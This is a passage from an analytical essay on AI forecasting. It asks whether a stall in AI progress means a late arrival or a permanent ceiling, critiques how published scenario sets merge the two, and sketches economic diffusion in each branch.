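| 2035 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 2045 | 8.9 | 9.4 |
| 2050 | 16.0 | 17.8 |
| 2060 | 40.0 | 53.3 |
| 2070 | 64.0 | 106.7 |
| 2090 | 78.8 | 155.2 |

The first curve has a lasting ceiling, and the second crosses the threshold in 2068. In 2035 they differ by about 1.5%, which is probably less than the error in any measure of AI capability.

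*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) shows that even perfect data may not reveal a curve's ceiling. In one family of S-curves, growth is exactly exponential until the score reaches half the ceiling, then slows. Curves with ceilings of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 are therefore identical up to a score of 0.25, and even infinitely many exact measurements below that score could not tell them apart. Someone who assumes a logistic curve can calculate a ceiling from early data, but the answer comes from the assumption. Even when the curve is logistic, the estimate is poor. In a test in *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021), early and middle data left an extremely wide range for the ceiling.

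These errors tend to place the slowdown too early. Sandberg and colleagues find that forecasters who use S-curves typically expect the slowdown to begin soon. The geologist M. King Hubbert predicted in 1956 that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000, and later forecasters kept announcing an imminent peak while production rose. A paper published in July 2020 predicted that the COVID-19 pandemic would peak that October, with about 14 million infections in total. By September 2021, the count was at least ten times as high. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of forecasting methods, explains that fitting programs flatten the curve as early and as low as their constraints allow, and so advises forecasters to prefer the fit with the highest ceiling.

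*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits S-curves to METR's time-horizon data, with separate curves for base models and for the ability to reason at length. The base-model curve passes its midpoint just after September 2024, and the reasoning curve was due to pass its midpoint soon after the paper appeared in February 2026. The paper therefore forecast a plateau in the near future. The S-curve may fit the past better than METR's exponential, but the height of the plateau depends on a midpoint that the reasoning curve had not yet reached.

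Data from after the midpoint of an S-curve show where its ceiling is, but only for the process that produced the curve. The review's COVID-19 example, from America in 2020, has two S-curves, one after the other. A method of building AI could likewise visibly level off, and the next method could start a new curve from that level.

### What years of waiting are worth

Even without a usable curve, the years themselves carry some information, because each one that passes without transformative AI is a little more likely if AI has a lasting ceiling. Suppose a forecaster gives 20% to a ceiling and 80% to a rival view in which transformative AI has a 3% chance of arriving each year. On the rival view, the chance of ten years without arrival is 0.97¹⁰, or about 74%. Under a ceiling, it is 100%. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of a ceiling is

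0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.74) = 25%

After a flat stretch of thirty years, the probability of a ceiling is 38%. It passes 50% after about 46 years and 90% after about 118. Someone who started out fairly open to a ceiling would have to wait longer than most lifetimes to be nearly sure of it.

The answer depends heavily on the rival. Every row of the table starts from 20% and counts from the beginning of 2027. The last row uses the hazard from the earlier example, in which arrival comes either this decade or much later.

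| Rival's yearly chance of arrival | Ceiling after 10 years | Ceiling after 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 22% | 25% |
| 3% | 25% | 38% |
| 10% | 42% | 86% |
| 10% until 2032, then 2% | 34% | 43% |

The third row appears to give strong evidence for a ceiling only because its forecaster never considered a slow arrival. Suppose she instead gives 20% to a ceiling, 40% to a 10% yearly chance of arrival (the fast view) and 40% to a 1% yearly chance (the slow view). After thirty years without arrival, she should have 39% on the ceiling, 3% on the fast view and 58% on the slow view. The ceiling and the slow view each gain a little under 20 percentage points, and the odds between them move only from 2 to 1 in favour of the slow view to about 1.5 to 1. Years without arrival are good evidence against an early arrival, but it takes a long time before they help much in telling a late arrival from none.

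### Davidson's "impossible" hypothesis

In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Tom Davidson worked through an extreme version of this update. He asked what someone should believe about AGI if they knew only how much effort people had put in since 1956 and that it had not yet succeeded. AGI here means computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. He treated each year as a trial with a constant but unknown chance of success. He also considered starting with a 20% probability that AGI is impossible and raising it after each failed year.

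One possible rival is Laplace's rule of succession, which starts with every value of the unknown chance equally likely. Under this rule, the chance that the first year fails is 1/2. If it does fail, the chance that the second fails is 2/3, then 3/4, and so on up to 64/65 for the 64th year, 2020. Nearly everything cancels when these are multiplied together, leaving 1/65. The 80% on the rival therefore shrinks to 0.8 ÷ 65, or about 0.012, while the 20% on impossibility stays at 0.2. The new probability that AGI is impossible is 0.2 ÷ 0.212, or 94%. (Davidson's own figure for this example is 92%; the small gap doesn't affect the argument.)

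A strong conclusion from so little evidence is suspicious. The problem is mainly the high probability that Laplace's rule assigns to the first year. It gives researchers a 50% chance of building AGI in 1956 and a 91% chance of doing so within ten years. The conclusion also depends on the length of each trial. If each month counts as a trial, the same 64 years contain 768 failures, and the probability that AGI is impossible rises to 99.5%.

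Davidson solves this by choosing a lower chance for the first trial, based on how long other ambitious research projects have taken. If that chance is 1/*N* and the prior otherwise follows Laplace's rule, the chance of 64 failures in a row is (*N* − 1) ÷ (*N* + 63).

| Chance of AGI in the first year | Chance of no AGI by the end of 2020 | "Impossible" rises from 20% to |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1.5% | 94% |
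| 1/10 | 12% | 67% |
| 1/50 | 43% | 37% |
| 1/100 | 61% | 29% |
| 1/300 | 82% | 23% |
| 1/1000 | 94% | 21% |

A flat stretch supports impossibility most strongly when the rival hypothesis is most optimistic, because that hypothesis made a flat stretch least likely. Davidson prefers first-year chances of success between 1/1000 and 1/100, for which the update is small. He justifies this partly by saying that higher values lead to implausibly large updates towards impossibility. That reasoning is a little circular, since it rejects an input for its output, but he also argues independently that highly ambitious projects rarely succeed in their first year.

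Davidson says that a constant chance per trial is unrealistic. A 1956 computer was far less likely to be able to run an AGI than a 2020 computer, so the early failures should count for less. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) notes that if the count began in antiquity, a constant chance would make an ancient year as promising as a recent one. Starting the count in 2000, Davidson's rough date for when enough computing power to run a human brain became affordable, leaves only 20 failures. With a first-year chance of 1/100, the probability that AGI is impossible then reaches 23% instead of 29%.

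Davidson's "impossible" hypothesis also covers fewer cases than a lasting ceiling does. All his other hypotheses make AGI certain eventually if research effort keeps growing without limit. He has no separate hypothesis for a world in which AGI is possible but nobody ever finds it, or in which people permanently stop looking.

### Evidence about causes

The tutorial by Mudunkotuwa and colleagues says that before using any graph or test, statisticians should ask doctors whether a cure makes sense for the disease and how late relapses can come. In one leukaemia trial it covers, a long plateau after seven years was persuasive partly because doctors already regarded patients who survive five years as typically cured. The same order makes sense for AI. If an experiment gave a result four times as likely under a lasting ceiling as under late arrival, it would raise a 20% belief in a ceiling to 50%.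 Waiting would take 46 years to have the same effect if late arrival meant a 3% chance of arrival each year.

Recent data on pretraining can mislead a reader who lacks such evidence. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for solving problems. Pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, measures how well the model does in the first stage. As Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, testers average the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that came next. A model that gave every correct token a 50% chance would score 0.69, and one that gave each an 80% chance would score 0.22.

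Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's loss record in November 2026. His *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) argues that this measure is key to understanding progress in AI. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the record for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after a break in February 2026. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, fell by about 2% a year before the break and about 14% a year after it.

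Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 scored barely better on perplexity than GPT-4, although nearly three years separated the two models. Someone who saw only those two scores at the end of 2025 might have concluded that pretraining had hit its limit, a few weeks before the flat stretch ended. GPT-4.5's score was a clue to the cause of the flat stretch. This larger model, which OpenAI released during the stretch, scored about as well as the later GPT-5.5, so bigger networks were still predicting better.

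AI also kept improving while pretraining stood still. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, likewise stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. So a flat loss curve can show at most that one way of improving AI has stalled.

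People still disagree about why OpenAI's record rose above its earlier trend. The forum commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of accumulated research and computing power at once. That would be a shorter version of the long stall, including the jump. gw doesn't claim to know that this is true but considers it the leading explanation. Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, though he notes that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens during the period and that its test sample was small.

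Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would help more than extra years of data. If the loss stays flat while a developer uses a hundred times as much compute, the method is probably near its limit. The chart gives no evidence about a limit if the loss stayed flat because compute did.

The same question arises with time horizons. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on an update of METR's estimates, the doubling time for newer models had shortened from about seven months to about 3.5, or roughly tenfold growth a year. An accelerating trend makes a ceiling at the present level less likely, but it is little evidence for or against a higher ceiling, because an S-curve also accelerates until its midpoint. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reports that METR's public plot ended with Anthropic's Claude Mythos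 in May 2026.

It may be more useful to look at which abilities are speeding up. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found an acceleration on three of four measures around the time reasoning models arrived. The exception was an index built from WeirdML, a test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. If so, the lack of acceleration reflects where developers directed their effort. It would suggest a ceiling if they trained models hard on such tasks for years without gains.

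Davidson changed his mind on evidence of this kind in November 2026. In *Updates from METR report*, he describes a strong shift towards shorter timelines after METR reported that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic more than he had expected. His 1956 model would have moved slightly towards longer timelines, because another year had passed without success.

Returns on investment affect how strongly a flat stretch counts as evidence of a ceiling. Davidson's framework can count trials by effort instead of by year, with each 1% rise in the compute behind the largest AI system as one trial. At the recent pace of fivefold growth a year, a year contains about 162 trials. At 10% growth, which might follow an investment bust, it contains fewer than ten. Three flat years during a boom would therefore be stronger evidence against the method than thirty flat years after a bust. A flat stretch that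 began after investors lost patience would mostly show that people had stopped trying, and investment could resume. One that began while companies were still getting good returns and increasing their spending would be harder to explain without a technical limit.

The best sign of a lasting ceiling would probably be several unrelated methods failing at the same level for the same reason. Suppose developers are trying three methods, and without a common barrier each would have a 50% chance of stalling within a decade. If the methods stall independently, the chance that all three stall is 12.5%. With a common barrier, all three would certainly stall. Seeing all three stall would therefore raise a 20% belief in a ceiling to 67%. But if all three methods depended on the same investors, a single funding collapse could stop them together. The chance of all three stalling without a barrier would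 then be 50%, and the same observation would raise the 20% belief only to 33%.

The timing of breakthroughs at different companies can help to separate these explanations. In a late-2026 addition to the forum thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the pseudonymous author points out that OpenAI's progress on a general capability index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. The author suspects that both gained from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which reached Anthropic later. If so, Anthropic was slower in 2024 and 2025 because it had not yet made full use of a method that a rival had already shown to work. That explanation would not fit a stall that every developer shared and that continued after each had tried the others' methods with plenty of money.

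## How and why scenario sets merge the two branches

During a flat stretch in AI progress, planners may be unable to tell a long stall from a permanent one, but they can still write both down as separate scenarios and test a plan against each. Few published scenario sets do this. A quick way to check a set is to see whether transformative AI ever arrives in its slowest branch.

### Slow branches that stop in 2030

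The OECD published four scenarios in February 2026. Hobbs and colleagues call the slower two "Progress Stalls" and "Progress Slows". In Progress Stalls, the best AI of mid-2030 closely resembles the best AI of 2025. In Progress Slows, AI keeps improving, but the length of task it can complete takes 30% longer to double than before. On the invented index, these would be a stall and a slow climb, but both descriptions end in 2030, and either path could lead to an arrival in 2060 or to none.

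Progress Stalls also covers causes that would last for very different lengths of time. Hobbs and colleagues mention limits in current training methods, shortages of compute or data, a drop in investment, public caution and government policy.

Their historical comparisons also suggest different end states. For Progress Stalls they chose passenger aircraft, whose speed rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and levelled off at about 500 knots, because drag increases sharply near the speed of sound. Airliners have stayed near that speed ever since, apart from a few supersonic ones that proved too expensive to replace, so this looks like a lasting ceiling. For Progress Slows they chose antibiotics. Discoveries slowed after the 1960s because researchers had already found the drugs that were easy to find with existing methods, and a new method could speed up discovery again. Hobbs and colleagues use both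 comparisons only to illustrate progress up to 2030.

The split between late and never does appear in their interviews. They asked nine technical experts "when, if ever" they expected AI with little or no human input to outperform people on most relevant capabilities. Some of the experts they consulted expected fairly slow progress until 2030 but thought AI would match or surpass people "in future decades". Others doubted it would do so even over decades. The scenarios do not cover this disagreement because it concerns what happens after they end.

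The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reuses the four scenarios in shorter form and omits the experts' disagreement. Its chapter on future capabilities adds that progress after 2030 is even harder to forecast, because data, chips, money and energy may run short but researchers may also find ways around these bottlenecks. The same chapter calls a loss of investment a "potential ceiling on capability progress", but the effect it describes is a slowdown, in which training compute grows more slowly and better algorithms still produce gains.

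The UK's Government Office for Science looks a little further in its outlooks to 2040. In one of them, Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028 because of limited compute, limited data and the weaknesses of current designs. The outlook suggests that transformative capabilities would then require fundamentally new AI architectures, and that developers would probably keep looking for them. A sudden breakthrough might catch institutions off guard, or the wait might have given them time to prepare. AI's economic legacy could also remain modest in this outlook, like that of information technology in the 1990s, but the office attributes that possibility to slow adoption, not a capability ceiling.

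In Open Frontier, conflict disrupts supply chains and makes compute scarce. The office expects AI to keep improving gradually in the 2030s, and mentions transformative AI "which may be developed within the decade". An arrival in the 2030s would hardly be late. In the two slow scenarios, transformative AI could therefore arrive within about ten years of 2030, much later, or never, and the office doesn't choose among these possibilities.

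### Ceilings that may not last

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, published a set of five scenarios in July 2025, each with two endings. In CFG's *The future of AI*, one assumption behind the slowest scenario, Plateau, is that AI capabilities "hit a hard ceiling" once developers have used up the high-quality data on the internet.

In early 2027, a fictional company called FrontierAI makes one last attempt to get past it, using five times as much compute as any public model and a new training method that combines next-word prediction with reinforcement learning. In one ending, "A bright winter", the new system is only modestly better, AI shares crash, and by 2029 people see AI as an ordinary tool. In the other, "Decentralised mayhem", the attempt succeeds. FrontierAI's new agent can work reliably for much longer, and four months later a rival releases a comparable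 model that anyone can download. By December 2027 a group of researchers has broken that model's safeguards, and a wave of automated hacking follows.

CFG's hard ceiling therefore lasts only months in one of its two endings. CFG seems to have meant a limit on what the existing method could gain from more data and compute, which a different method could get past. Neither ending goes beyond 2029, so even "A bright winter" could turn into a late arrival. CFG put deliberate restraint in a different scenario, Diplomacy, where competition leads developers to scale up again in the ending called "Unstable Pause".

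AI-Fizzle, the slowest of Aaronson and Barak's five worlds, has no final year, so a short horizon can't explain its ambiguity between late arrival and a lasting ceiling. In their 2023 post, AI "runs out of steam" fairly soon, and the 21st century does not become the "century of AI". They also say humanity could move between worlds. If AI stalled until 2060 and then became transformative, humanity would have spent a few decades in AI-Fizzle and then left it. Their comparison with fusion power is ambiguous too, because a technology that is always a couple of decades away never arrives, but people who say this about fusion are usually complaining about delay, and many still expect it to work.

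The wiki of LessWrong, an online forum with many discussions of AI risk, credits the term AI-Fizzle to Aaronson and Barak but defines it more strictly, as futures in which transformative AI "is never created". By this definition, a stall that ended in 2060 would not have been a fizzle. Two people in the 2040s could therefore agree that they lived in AI-Fizzle even if one meant only that AI had disappointed so far and the other meant that it always would.

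The wiki adds that AI's overall effect in these futures stays smaller than that of the industrial or computer revolution. But AI that had stopped improving for good could still, once widely used, matter as much as the computer did. Aaronson and Barak would probably call that world Futurama, their name for a beneficial AI revolution on the scale of earlier ones. A forecaster who used the probability of AI-Fizzle as the probability of a lasting ceiling would therefore miss ceilings of this kind.

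### A set that comes close to separating them

In *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future*, an article for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, the economist Anton Korinek (2023) described three futures: AGI in five years, AGI in 20 years, and business as usual, in which AGI never arrives. He defined AGI as AI that can understand, learn and perform any intellectual task that a human being can.

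Korinek and Suh set out the model behind the three futures in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). They divide human work into very small tasks and rank them by complexity, which they suggest measuring by how much computation a machine needs to do them. Machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that level rises exponentially. If there is a limit to how complex the tasks people can do are, machines eventually pass it and AGI arrives. If there is no limit, some tasks always remain for people, and AGI never arrives.

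Business as usual assumes there is no limit. Machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks in each period. Suppose the fraction is 3% a year (an invented figure). People would still be needed for about 40% of today's tasks after 30 years and about 5% after a century. The share would never reach zero, so AGI never arrives even though automation never stalls. Output and wages grow forever at roughly the pace of rich countries over the past century. In the two AGI futures, output grows about ten times as fast, and wages collapse as machines approach the last human tasks.

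The set is close to a forecast of whether and when AGI will arrive. Business as usual differs from the other two futures in whether AGI arrives, and those two differ from each other in when. Korinek gave each of the three a better than 10% chance. If business as usual means that AGI never arrives, he puts the probability that it eventually does between 20% and 90%.

But Korinek and Suh's scenarios include no late arrival. The latest date for AGI is 2043, 20 years after the article's publication, and the only option after that is never, so no scenario fits a forecaster who expects AGI in 2060. The model could easily represent that forecast with a higher limit on complexity or slower progress towards the limit. Korinek and Suh chose five and 20 years because the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had given that range in 2023.

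The "never" in business as usual is also narrower than a lasting ceiling, because it refers to machines doing every human task, and AI that did 95% of them might already be transformative. In Korinek and Suh's simulation, growth stays ordinary because the tasks depend on one another, so the work that only people can do limits what the rest can add to growth. Readers of the magazine article could easily miss the "never". The article says that in business as usual AI makes workers more productive and helps to create new jobs, and only a chart of task complexity connects this to AGI never arriving.

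Korinek and Suh's paper includes a fourth future that the article leaves out. In it, AI soon automates a large share of work, perhaps most cognitive jobs, but a long tail of harder tasks remains. Wages collapse at first, then recover once investment catches up and workers become scarce again. This is fairly close to the hard case of a ceiling near the transformative threshold.

Korinek's next set of scenarios no longer separated late arrival from a lasting ceiling. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) sorts its futures by the size of the economic change by 2030. Compared with a 2030 without AI, American output is 1.6% higher in the modest scenario, 8.3% higher in the substantial one and 32% higher in the extreme one. Korinek and his colleagues note that AI's effects on the labour market have been fairly muted so far. They say this could mean either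 that the effects will remain small or that the economy is at the very beginning of an extreme change. A late arrival is a third possibility, in which the effects stay small for decades and then become very large.

### Why the branches end up together

The table compares these sets by how their makers sorted the futures and where the story in the slowest branch ends.

| Set | Futures | Sorted by | Slowest branch ends |
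|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbs and colleagues, for the OECD | 4 | Pace of progress | 2030 |
| Government Office for Science, 2026 | 5 | Pace of progress, then five other uncertainties | 2030, with an outlook to 2040 |
| CFG | 5, with two endings each | Whether AI automates AI research, and how concentrated development is | 2029 |
| Aaronson and Barak | 5 | Size and kind of effect | No final year |
| Korinek, 2023 | 3 | Whether and when AGI comes | No final year |
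| Korinek and colleagues, 2026 | 3 | Size of economic change | 2030 |

Ending a scenario set around 2030 is enough to merge the two branches, because a late arrival and a lasting ceiling can be identical until then. There are sensible reasons to stop that early. The UK office says that outcomes become much more uncertain towards 2040, and the OECD's experts had little confidence in their predictions even for 2030. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 largely because they model only cognitive work, and advances in robotics could change the outcomes after that.

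Sorting futures by pace also merges the branches, because "slow" is relative to a starting point that changes over time. The slowest future in the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), which the office wrote in 2023, was "AI Disappoints", in which AI had improved somewhat since the early 2020s but more slowly than many people expected. In the 2026 edition, even the lowest capability score for 2030 corresponds to AI that is much more capable than it was in 2026 and writes nearly all code.

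The OECD's slowest scenario, Progress Stalls, became outdated even sooner. Hobbs and colleagues used evidence up to October 2025 and assumed that under this scenario AI in mid-2030 could complete software tasks of about four hours half the time. By February 2026, the month they published, the figure had already reached about 12 hours on METR's measure, according to the UK office. Progress Stalls was therefore wrong about software, but a lasting ceiling could still exist at a higher level. A branch defined by pace doesn't specify such a level, so it can't show how high a ceiling would have to be.

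"Slow" also has a special meaning in discussions of AI takeoff, the period when AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) explains that scenarios usually distinguish a slow takeoff from a fast one. In a slow takeoff, progress is continuous and observable, but it may still be faster than exponential. Transformative AI arrives in both cases, and may arrive soon. A planner who matched the "slow" branches of several publications could therefore be comparing a takeoff with a plateau.

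Limits on the number of scenarios also contribute to the merging. For its 2023 set, the UK office chose five uncertainties with two extreme outcomes each, which gave 32 combinations. Removing the implausible ones left 13, and experts voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative. CFG reduced 25 factors to nine yes-or-no questions, which gives 512 combinations. It wanted no more than about ten scenarios, so it discarded many combinations and grouped the rest.

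One of CFG's nine questions was whether AI agents could make AI research and development as a whole at least three times faster. A "no" could mean either "not yet" or "never". CFG also considered asking whether developers would get past the data wall, the shortage of good training text, but left this question out because it judged that the data wall mattered mainly through its effect on automated research. As a result, this possible cause of a ceiling was covered only by a question about what had happened so far.

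Splitting the slow scenarios would not make a set much longer. The UK office would need seven scenarios instead of five if it divided both Slow Burn and Open Frontier. But the office used its extra slow scenario to show differences that ministers would face by 2030, such as the openness of AI and how much harm it causes. The difference between late arrival and a lasting ceiling would not have affected them by then.

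Set-makers have another reason to merge the branches when the same near-term policies suit both. The 2023 set ends with some "low regret" actions that would help in all of its futures, including reducing bias in AI systems, teaching people to use AI well and working with other governments. These would be useful whether transformative AI came in 2060 or never. CFG applied a similar test when it grouped its combinations, giving a changed factor its own scenario only if the change altered what the scenario meant for decisions.

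Finally, nobody can confirm that a capability ceiling is permanent. The UK office advises planners to ask what measurements would show which of its futures is unfolding. Korinek recommends tracking benchmarks, investment, adoption and economic statistics, but all four could look much the same in a long stall as in a permanent one.

Aaronson and Barak modelled their post on a 1995 paper by the computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo, and the comparison makes this difficulty clear. Impagliazzo described five worlds based on mutually exclusive mathematical conjectures about how hard certain computing problems are, so a proof could show which world we live in. Aaronson and Barak note that AI's impact also depends on human discoveries and on social and legal choices. No proof could establish that people will never make the missing discovery, and it is easier to write that AI has run out of steam.

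### When merging does no harm

Most of these choices are reasonable for the sets' purpose. Many of the plans that policymakers test against them will have ended by the early 2030s. An official may test every policy properly against five futures but give up if there are ten. Set-makers can also issue new editions, as the UK office did after three years, and add the distinction then if progress does slow. None of the sets is presented as covering every possible future, and CFG acknowledges that its grouping lost some nuance.

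There is also a precise condition under which merging costs nothing. Suppose a planner is sure that she is in the slow branch, and let *q* be her probability that transformative AI eventually arrives. The value of any action she could take is then

value = *q* × (value if AI arrives late) + (1 − *q*) × (value if the ceiling lasts)

If every consequence of the action comes before the two paths diverge, the two values on the right are equal and *q* cancels out. She would make the same choice whether *q* were 10% or 90%, so separating the branches wouldn't help her decide. Merging them is therefore harmless if the same is true of every decision at stake.

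A decision pays off, in this sense, only when all its consequences have occurred, including the loss of any opportunities it closes. A two-year contract for AI software probably meets this condition. Closing a research institute in 2030 might seem to meet it too, because the savings are immediate, but the loss may come decades later, when a breakthrough suddenly requires expertise that nobody has.

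A real planner also would not know when the paths will diverge, which happens in 2058 in the invented long stall. If a breakthrough has a 3% chance of happening each year, the chance that it comes is 14% within five years, 26% within ten and 46% within 20. Merging a long stall with a permanent one is then nearly harmless for a decision with a five-year horizon, but over 20 years the chance that the paths stay together is close to even. The paths diverge sooner if the late arrival is a slow climb. On the invented index, the slow climb is nine points above the permanent stall by 2035, and by then a college that chose its courses in 2028 could have misjudged which skills employers would want.

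Even when the condition fails, merging does no harm if the same action is best on both paths. The low-regret actions may be examples. But a planner can only tell whether the same action is best by writing out both paths and comparing the results, so she can't use this as a reason to skip the comparison.

Some published conclusions depend on an unstated assumption that AI's limits will last. Aaronson and Barak write that regulation is "not terribly important" if AI fizzles. That is plausible if the fizzle is permanent, but if AI could recover in the 2050s, rules written before then might matter a great deal. Korinek and colleagues say that modest economic effects would require correspondingly small changes to institutions. Their modest scenario ends in 2030, so it supports that conclusion only for changes that a country could still make in time if the effects grew later.

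Avoiding this problem would not take many more pages. CFG already gives each scenario two endings, and it could add two later ones to "A bright winter", one with a breakthrough in 2060 and one in which nobody has found a way forward by 2100.

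## How AI spreads through the economy in each branch

A scenario set that followed its slow branch to 2060 or 2100 would have to describe the years in between, when most people would know AI through the systems their employers, doctors and schools had installed. If the capability frontier has stopped for good, sellers end up offering much the same thing and buyers have time to learn to use it. If the frontier is still advancing, slowly or in jumps, a firm has to guess what will come next before it spends money, and whoever reaches the next level first can charge for it.

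### Catching up with a frontier that has stopped

Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, trace such falls to better chips, which turn a dollar into more computation, and better algorithms, which turn computation into more performance:

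performance = *algorithms*(*chips*(money spent))

Both functions improve over time, so a given level of performance costs less and more people can reach it, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. A given budget also buys more performance, which they call the performance effect. Because of the performance effect, a developer that spends more than its rivals can stay ahead even while its old capabilities spread to everyone else.

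Under a ceiling, efficiency gains no longer improve the leader's performance (the performance effect), but they still let others reach a given capability with less money (the access effect). Suppose every tenfold rise in effective compute adds five points to the invented index. A leader that spends $10 billion on training is then 10 points ahead of a follower that spends $100 million, and efficiency gains raise both equally until the frontier stops for good at 60. The follower, at 50, needs a hundredfold efficiency gain to catch up. If efficiency improves fourfold a year, roughly the rate Genewein and colleagues estimate for the cost of a fixed AI task, that takes a little over three years. A laboratory with $1 million would need less than seven. If only chips kept improving, at 1.4-fold a year, the waits would be about 14 and 27 years.

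The gap closes only if AI performance stops improving. It would not close if a funding bust froze every budget, because the same money would still buy a better model each year.

Individual jobs can also reach a ceiling while the frontier keeps moving. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a voice control that has to recognise a fixed set of commands, which gains nothing from a model that knows more rare words. In payroll work, followers might therefore catch up and prices collapse while drug companies still pay for the newest model. Fixed-frontier diffusion will probably happen in some jobs in every branch, but it eventually happens in all jobs only if there is a lasting ceiling.

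Leaders have some ways to keep their position. They can build AI into products that customers already use, as Google did with its search engine and office software, so that switching is inconvenient. They can use early profits to achieve economies of scale. In trading or litigation, where the point is to beat an opponent, a tiny advantage may be worth a great deal. A leader can also run more copies, or faster ones, of a model that everyone has. Apart from the edge in trading or litigation, these advantages don't depend on having the better model, and competition authorities have dealt with similar ones in other industries.

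### How far behind the followers are

Open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download, give some idea of how long catching up would take. In *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI put their average lag at around three months in October 2025. In May 2026, it put the average lag since January at four months, or 8 points on its capability index, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

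Other measurements put open models further behind. In October 2026, Epoch AI found a lag of six to seven months on cyber skills. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated a lag of four to seven months for GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June, compared with six to ten months in its earlier internal tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones. One plausible reason is that developers tune their models to public tests, in which case the shorter figures understate the lag.

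All these figures are also backward-looking. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, measured the time since a closed model first matched an open model's score. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index from the firm Artificial Analysis, level with a closed model 3.4 months older, but the best closed model had already reached 60. It was still unknown how long open models would take to reach 60.

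These lags suggest that if the frontier had stopped advancing in mid-2026, anyone could have downloaded a model about as good as the best within a year or so. The estimate is rough because followers partly depend on the leaders. They can train on a stronger model's answers or hire the people who built it. They could still do both after a stop, but investors might lose interest in funding their efforts to catch up.

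Followers already matter commercially. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that lifted Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion. They add that nobody had used DeepSeek's celebrated R1 model, released in January 2025, for economically valuable work.

### Prices of a fixed capability and prices of the best

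Epoch AI tracked the lowest price of reaching fixed levels of performance on six benchmarks. The price of matching GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions fell fortyfold a year. Across the performance levels, the rate ranged from ninefold to 900-fold a year, though the fastest falls were recent and might not last.

Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that model prices halved every 1.10 years in the economy class and every 1.55 years in the middle class. Flagship prices showed almost no trend, partly because models that reason at length before answering cost on average 31.5 times as much as others.

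The two sets of results differ in much the same way as the branches do. While developers keep replacing the flagship with something more capable, its price can stay high for years even as the price of last year's abilities collapses. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that harder tasks take more steps, so a new ability costs a lot to use at first, and having more users doesn't spread that cost as it would the cost of training. Once the ability exists, the cost of using it falls fast. Under a lasting ceiling there are no new abilities, and the flagship eventually becomes cheap to use.

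At Du's economy-class rate, $1,000 worth of AI use would cost less than $2 ten years later. That pace looks optimistic, because research and investment would probably shrink after a stop. But even if prices halved only every three years, the same use would cost about $100 after ten years. Either way, the model's price would soon stop being the reason most firms don't use it.

### Decades of adoption after the last improvement

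Firms would still have other reasons to hold back on adopting AI. When the OECD asked institutions that help firms adopt AI about the obstacles, they stressed uncertainty about the return on investment, according to *The goals and practices of institutions supporting the diffusion of artificial intelligence*. Managers struggle to see how AI would help with their own problems and underestimate how much of the firm would have to change to use it.

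In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue more broadly that AI spreads slowly. They cite a finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that this use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Adoption is even slower in high-stakes uses. They looked at about 50 applications that predict people's behaviour or outcomes, such as criminal risk scores, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Hospitals had reason for caution because a widely used tool for predicting sepsis missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which in practice meant that the doctor had already spotted the problem.

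Adoption can keep rising long after AI capability stops improving. As an example with invented numbers, suppose capability stops improving for good in 2028, when 5% of the firms that could benefit have reorganised around AI. Suppose the ratio of adopters to non-adopters then doubles every four years, and full adoption would raise the economy's output by 20%.

| Year | Firms that have adopted | Growth added that year |
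|---|---|---|
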